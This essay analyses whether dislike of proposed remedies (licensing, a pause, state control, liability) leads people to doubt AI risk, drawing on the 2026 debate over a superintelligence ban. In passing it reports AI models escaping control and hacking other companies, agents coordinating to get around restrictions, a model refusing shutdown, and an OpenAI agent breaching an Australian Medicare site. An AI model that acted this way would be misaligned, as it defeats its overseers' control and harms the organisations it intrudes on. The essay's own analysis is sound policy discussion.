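An ordinary poll is much too small to test for solution aversion. A sample of 3,000 might include 1,350 Republicans, or 270 for each of five versions of the survey, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. In Kahan and colleagues' climate-engineering experiment, the effect on ratings of the study corresponded to a gap of about 7 points.

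Researchers could save money by asking for a probability from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. If the answers had a standard deviation of 28 points, about 490 people per group would be enough to detect a 5-point change in the average. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be another partial test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that it interviewed 1,241 of its participants from early 2026 again in June and July. With suitable questions, a panel like this could show whether people who disliked regulation at the start later became less worried about AI. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because those people may also have heard different news between interviews.

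Comparing parties may also be the wrong approach for AI, because so many Republicans favour regulation. If proposing licensing lowers belief in the risk by 5 points among people who dislike licensing, but only 40% of Republicans dislike it, the average Republican's belief will fall by 2 points. Detecting that would take about 9,800 Republicans per group. It would be more efficient to recruit people who said a week earlier that they dislike licensing, whatever their party, and compare them with people who don't. This comparison would also help if a drastic remedy makes a danger sound more serious. A pause may alarm everybody a little, but solution aversion predicts that people who dislike it will end up less alarmed than people who don't.

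State control of AI would be a good test of whether solution aversion occurs in both parties. Democrats have recently had less faith than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, so under a Republican president they may dislike state control more than Republicans do. If they do, and the theory is right, hearing about state control should lower Democrats' belief in the danger.

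## Licensing, pauses and state control in the public debate on AI

Until someone runs such an experiment, the public debate provides a rougher check. If solution aversion strongly affects beliefs about AI, people who detest a remedy should often play down the danger too. Some did in 2026, but several free-market critics of a proposed ban on superintelligence accepted that advanced AI raises real concerns and argued against the ban itself.

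Much of the argument was about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on September 3, 2026. The bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, temporarily pause other advanced AI development, and introduce licensing when the pause ends. Someone can therefore oppose the bill while supporting part of it.

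### Licensing

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced AI systems. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the safety rules. Any licensing law has to specify which systems are advanced enough to need a licence, what a company must show to get one, and what happens to a system that fails.

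Licensing offends people who think companies should be free to sell a product unless somebody can show it does harm. Their best arguments are practical. An official who approves a dangerous system may lose her job, while an official who delays a system that would have discovered a new drug will probably never hear from the patients who needed it. So the agency will tend to be too cautious. Licensing also favours large companies. A company with $50 billion in revenue can easily afford a $20 million safety review, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank probably can't.

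Solution aversion predicts that people who believe in free markets will doubt the danger of AI more after hearing about a proposed licensing agency than after hearing about a proposed liability rule, even though neither proposal changes how dangerous AI is.

Other critics distrust the people who call for government action. The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026) describes AI as the "socialist senator's" convenient excuse for more government control over the industry. This accusation against Sanders could be true even if AI is extremely dangerous, since politicians can use real dangers as excuses.

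Critics more often target the AI companies. In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would help it and hurt start-ups. Of the proposed remedies, licensing fits this accusation best.

Critics on the left make a different accusation, that AI companies benefit from warnings about existential risk. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that tobacco companies responded to evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research, whereas AI executives talk about how dangerous their products might become. In March 2023, some of these executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. European politicians were then negotiating a law on problems that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and deepfakes.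 Kayser-Bril argues that talk of the end of civilization made these problems look small, and made it seem that only the companies could control what they had built. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning that September, praised voluntary rules in the United States, and later pushed to weaken the European law.

The two accusations give the companies opposite aims. Sacks thought Anthropic was raising alarm to get regulation, and Kayser-Bril thinks the industry did so to avoid it. Both could be right, because a company might want a licensing law that burdens its rivals but not a discrimination law that burdens itself. But if any policy a company supports can count as evidence of a hidden motive, its support for a particular policy is only weak evidence of one.

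Kayser-Bril also points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. Executives rarely say that their own product could destroy civilization. Kayser-Bril takes this as a sign of a clever strategy, but it could also mean that they believe what they are saying. The accusation applies only to warnings from people who would profit, so it gives no reason to discount a warning from an academic with no stake in the industry.

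Solution aversion in its usual form doesn't explain Kayser-Bril's doubts, because Kayser-Bril wants more regulation of AI. Source inference is a better fit, since Kayser-Bril openly gives the companies' behaviour as a reason for doubt. One could also argue that Kayser-Bril dislikes voluntary rules and so doubts the danger that companies use to promote them, but source inference is the simpler explanation.

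### A pause or a ban

To enforce a pause, a government has to define which work must stop, detect companies that carry on, and decide when they can start again. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the pause would end once a federal regulator had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models, but the ban on superintelligence would have no end date. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach human-level performance, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

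A ban offends supporters of free markets even more than licensing does, because companies couldn't get permission by passing safety tests. It also offends people who value free scientific inquiry, hope that AI will cure their diseases, or fear that China would take the lead. If the theory of solution aversion is right, all of them should be tempted to doubt the risk.

The sponsors base their case on recent incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their systems escaped control and hacked into other companies. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The same companies had earlier promised to stop or delay development if safety fell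 behind, so Sanders and Casar can argue that they only want to hold the companies to those promises.

Some supporters have a lot to lose from a ban. Fortune's article quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who works on software at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. It is hard to accuse them of exaggerating the danger to get a remedy that suits them, though they may be mistaken.

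Others support a ban while saying they wish it weren't necessary. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defends banning even research into better algorithms. It argues that a single paper in 2017 made it practical to train today's language models on specialized chips. It also argues that if further discoveries made it possible to train a superintelligence on home computers, governments would need far more intrusive measures to prevent it, and those measures would fail sooner. The page calls this "very bad news, and not what we wish were true".

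In August 2026, before announcing the bill, Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to call for a pause. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, replied for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The reply goes through Sanders's evidence piece by piece:

- In the Anthropic and Meta incidents, testers had accidentally given the models internet access during exercises designed to work without it. Londoño blames the testers, since the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.
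- The OpenAI incident was more serious. A model attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in a way its testers hadn't foreseen. But both companies learned about weaknesses they could then fix.
- Scientists had used AI to create new viruses, but these viruses kill bacteria, including some that had become resistant to a natural virus. They could help to treat infections that drugs no longer cure.

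Londoño's main argument against a pause is that it would help attackers. Criminals don't need the newest model because they can make up for a weaker one with more skilled labour. Defenders stay ahead by having better models than criminals, and would lose this advantage if development stopped. This is a serious argument that someone very worried about AI could accept. Whether it is right depends mainly on whether better models help defenders more than attackers, and whether the models would themselves become attackers.

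Londoño also states that the possibility of losing control of frontier AI "should be taken seriously", so dislike of a pause doesn't seem to have led to outright denial. Still, Londoño finds that none of Sanders's examples is a good reason for alarm. This resembles the climate-engineering experiment by Kahan and colleagues, in which the remedy affected how people rated a particular study much more than it affected their belief in climate risk. A single article can't show that the same thing happened here, and Londoño may be right about the examples.

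Blaming the testers doesn't make the incidents much less worrying. If a mistake in setting up a test is enough for a model to break into a real company, such mistakes are part of the danger, and people will go on making them. The reply about viruses is stronger as an account of what the scientists made, but Sanders's office was concerned about what others could make with similar methods. A technique can be useful against infections and also help somebody build a weapon.

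In November, the libertarian magazine Reason published *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which concentrates on the text of the bill. The bill would ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of them is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can already "automate research to build smarter AI". If that is correct, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies have already built. The magazine also objects that people could face criminal penalties for recklessness, even if they did not intend to break the law, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly designing better AI) without defining it.

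These are good objections to the drafting, and none requires doubting the danger. A person who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone has an even stronger reason to want a law that courts can apply. Amending the bill could also resolve most of the objections. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican support.

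The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology policy think tank, called banning advances in AI a "profound mistake" that would delay medical breakthroughs and keep prices high. But it acknowledged that advanced AI "presents real questions" that policymakers should take seriously. This concession is much vaguer than Londoño's, because a "real question" needn't be about a catastrophe.

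The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* avoids judging the risk. It mentions Sanders's worry that AI will soon be smarter than people, adds "Whether or not that is true", and opposes a moratorium partly because China isn't slowing down. If a pause in one country would only change who builds a dangerous system, we can reject it without deciding how dangerous the system is. However, the bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. We need to know how large the danger is to decide whether such agreements are worth the trouble.

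The psychologist Gary Marcus opposed the bill for a narrower reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says there is "a lot to like" in the bill, that the country certainly needs an AI agency, and that a temporary pause of several years may be necessary. But he rejects a permanent ban by one country. Pollsters who asked only whether people support the bill would group Marcus with people who think AI needs no regulation at all.

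### State control

In June 2026, Sanders moved some way toward state control of AI with a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Fortune reports that a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies would pay for it. The state wouldn't necessarily use the fund to tell any company what to build.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose measures that would give governments much more power over computing. According to an article in Reason, they want governments to monitor powerful computers, forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips without oversight, and make AI research a crime. An international coalition would destroy rogue data centers, with airstrikes if necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares say these measures wouldn't make much difference to most people's daily lives or to the power of the state.

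Many people will find the claim about state power hard to believe. A government that knows where every advanced chip is and can imprison people for publishing an algorithm could use those powers for other purposes. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and tax collectors, who can refuse to obey. A government that owned the only AI systems able to do that work would also depend much less on anyone's consent. People on the left and right can both fear this, especially when the other party is in power.

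In *Bernie Sanders wants to seize the means of information with AI*, Whittington attacks the wealth fund in more traditional terms, reminding readers that the Soviet Union fell and accusing Sanders of a "lust for power". Neither point is about whether AI is dangerous.

Fear of concentrated government power is a difficult case for solution aversion. A carbon tax is equally unpleasant whether or not the planet is warming, so someone who hates the tax can comfortably deny the warming. But the strongest reason to fear state control of AI is that AI may become extremely powerful. A person who thinks language models are overrated has less reason to worry about the government owning them. So some people who strongly oppose state control should believe more in AI's dangers, even if they worry about a government misusing AI and not about AI escaping human control. Researchers testing this would have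 to ask about the two dangers separately.

In China, by contrast, the government already has great power over companies, and the Communist Party has no ideological objection to using it. In November 2026, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

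Solution aversion predicts this, since people who don't mind state control have no need to deny a danger that would justify it. Solution attraction would even predict some exaggeration. But the Party was just as comfortable with state control in earlier years, when its leading publications used milder language, so something else must explain the change. The obvious candidate is that AI became more capable. The essay may also serve China's diplomatic aims, since its subject is global governance. And because it appeared in a Party journal, it is evidence of what officials are willing to publish, which may differ from what ordinary Chinese people believe.

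### Conservatives who want AI rules

Some American conservatives want AI regulated and cite its dangers as their reason, whereas a simple left-right account would predict that they doubt the dangers because they dislike regulation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump's movement, makes the case for regulation in a Washington Examiner essay, *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026). Thayer argues that conservatives have always passed laws to protect families, wages and national security when markets failed to do so. He repeats warnings by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and mentions an experiment in which an OpenAI model "refused to shut down". He also describes chatbots harming children, and a few companies with political biases influencing what the public thinks.

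Thayer wants "targeted" rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, and says this doesn't require "heavy-handed regulation". So Thayer could accept the danger and still dislike licensing, a pause and state control. Defenders of solution aversion might say Thayer fits their theory well, because a conservative who has found an acceptable remedy has less need to deny the problem. They could also point out that the theory is about disliking a remedy, and nationalist conservatives often dislike regulation less than libertarians do.

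We know Thayer's attitude to regulation only from the essay that expresses alarm about AI. If we count conservatives as averse to regulation only when they doubt the danger, no conservative's views could count against the theory. We would need to know what Thayer thought about regulating technology companies before AI became an issue, and even then Thayer's alarm might have other causes.

Party leaders also send conservatives mixed cues. Fortune reports that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. His former adviser Steve Bannon, however, attended a conference on the issue alongside Sanders. Unlike the president, the executives Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all called for more oversight. A Republican who wants to follow her side would have trouble working out how dangerous it thinks AI is.

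### Four positions

We can sort most of these statements by the views they express on the risk and on a particular remedy. The table covers only what people wrote or said, not why they said it.

| Position | Example | The risk | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the risk and the remedy | Scholz, quoted by Fortune | Catastrophe is the most likely outcome | A ban would be "a positive change" |
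| Accepts the risk, rejects the remedy | Londoño | Loss of control deserves serious attention | A pause would help attackers |
| Doubts the risk, rejects the remedy | Reason, on Yudkowsky and Soares | The article's title denies it | Treats their measures with suspicion |
| Doubts the risk because of who proposes the remedy | Kayser-Bril | Fears owe more to films than to facts | The moratorium call may have had another aim |

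Some statements don't fit neatly into one row. The Washington Examiner's "Whether or not that is true" leaves open whether the risk is real, and the November article in Reason discusses the bill without taking a clear position on the danger. Marcus would be in the first row if the remedy were an agency and in the second if it were a permanent ban. The Patriot Post comes close to the fourth position, but it suspects Sanders of using AI as an excuse, which is different from doubting that AI is dangerous.

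The third position looks most like solution aversion. But when someone expresses both doubt about the danger and dislike of the remedies, readers can't tell from the statement which came first. Some people doubt the danger for technical reasons, whatever they think of the remedies. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that a model can pass a bar exam largely by recalling the law, which doesn't make it a competent lawyer, and that the idea of machines improving themselves without limit is flawed.

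The argument about self-improvement now looks weaker. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, as Reason reports. Anyone who still rejects the risk on technical grounds has to explain this acceleration, although it doesn't show that the improvement will continue without limit. But someone who ignores this evidence may be stubborn, badly informed or loyal to an earlier opinion, and have no strong feelings about a pause.

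The second position doesn't refute solution aversion either. Londoño might have been even more worried if Sanders had called for better testing instead of a pause. Professional policy writers also have reputations to protect, and flatly denying the danger would have been embarrassing after three companies had admitted that their models hacked other organizations. Ordinary readers who dislike a pause have less to lose by dismissing the whole subject.

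### The Medicare breach

Vague warnings about the future are easy to doubt, so it helps to look at how people respond to an actual incident. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance system, and took information without authorization. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it apologized for the breach and its slow response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

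The Australian government at first considered fairly modest rules. In September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that laws starting in 2027 might require AI companies to report security breaches. By November 10 the plans had grown to include a dedicated regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly.

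The criticism in these reports is of the government's response. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who could test the models. Several Australian AI experts had wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI, so they thought the government was doing too little. Neither the society nor these experts disputed that AI agents are dangerous, and OpenAI didn't deny what had happened.

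The most reassuring statements came from the politicians who were proposing the new rules. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said that its direct implications were minor. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that Australians should have "an enormous sense of confidence" in the country's cybersecurity agencies. Officials seem to have been more anxious in private. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts reveal worries in Canberra, as well as delays. Since politicians who wanted new rules publicly played down the incident, doing so is not reliable evidence that someone dislikes regulation.

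This is only weak evidence against solution aversion, because the reports don't quote anybody who opposes having a regulator at all. The breach was also undeniable once OpenAI had admitted it. An opponent of regulation would more likely accept the facts but deny that they show much about the future, as Londoño did with the earlier incidents. That judgment could be fair, since an agent copying information from a public statistics website is worrying but far from a threat to human survival.

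It was also unclear whether anyone had broken the law. The government's review therefore suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if an AI model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would be a criminal law, but like a liability rule, it would punish companies after harm occurs rather than require them to ask permission first.

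### Choosing a remedy for its appeal

If solution aversion affects beliefs about AI, people who want to warn supporters of free markets about its risks could propose a remedy that these listeners find acceptable. Kahan and colleagues recommended something similar for climate change. Liability is an obvious choice, because courts already make companies pay for damage that their products cause, and many people who oppose regulation think this is right. Mandatory insurance could strengthen liability, because insurers would inspect AI companies' safety measures and charge careless companies more, without any official having to decide which systems may exist.

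This is honest if the speaker thinks liability would help, and it doesn't require hiding the other options. A scientist could explain why AI might help amateurs build biological weapons, say that the possible responses range from liability to a pause, and describe what each would do. A listener who hates the idea of a pause would then see that she can accept the danger without supporting one.

But a remedy that appeals to one group may put off another, as the climate-engineering story did with egalitarians. People who distrust large companies may take a warning about AI less seriously if it ends with a proposal to leave safety to insurers.

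A mild remedy may also make the danger sound mild. If a speaker says that AI could kill everyone and then recommends that companies buy insurance, listeners may reasonably conclude that the speaker doesn't really expect that to happen. If they then find out that the speaker privately wants a pause and recommended insurance only because it sounded better, they will have good reason to trust the speaker's next warning less.

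The most important objection is that a remedy people like may not reduce the risk. Liability works badly for disasters that cost more than a company can pay. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to society is:

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

This is ten times what the measure costs. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion, however much damage it does. The expected benefit to the company is therefore at most:

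0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

A company that cared only about its own money would not spend $1 billion to save $0.5 billion. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so liability would deter the company even less.

Compulsory insurance could help if the cover were large enough. With cover of $2 trillion, the same safety measure would reduce expected claims by $2 billion, so an insurer could offer a discount large enough to make the measure worthwhile. However, insurers might refuse to cover so large a loss. If the law forbids companies to release a system without insurance, an insurer's refusal has the same effect as an agency's refusal to grant a licence. A believer in free markets may prefer that an insurer make this decision, but the rule would lose much of its appeal once people realized that it could keep products off the market.

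Liability might not have done much about the Medicare breach either, for the opposite reason. The direct harm was minor, so OpenAI would have owed little. The Australian government complained mainly that OpenAI had taken so long to report the breach, and liability gives a company a reason to keep quiet, because it must pay for any harm it admits to. A duty to report incidents would address this directly, but it is a regulation. Campaigners who recommend liability because it is popular could therefore persuade more people that AI is dangerous but get a law that barely reduces the danger.
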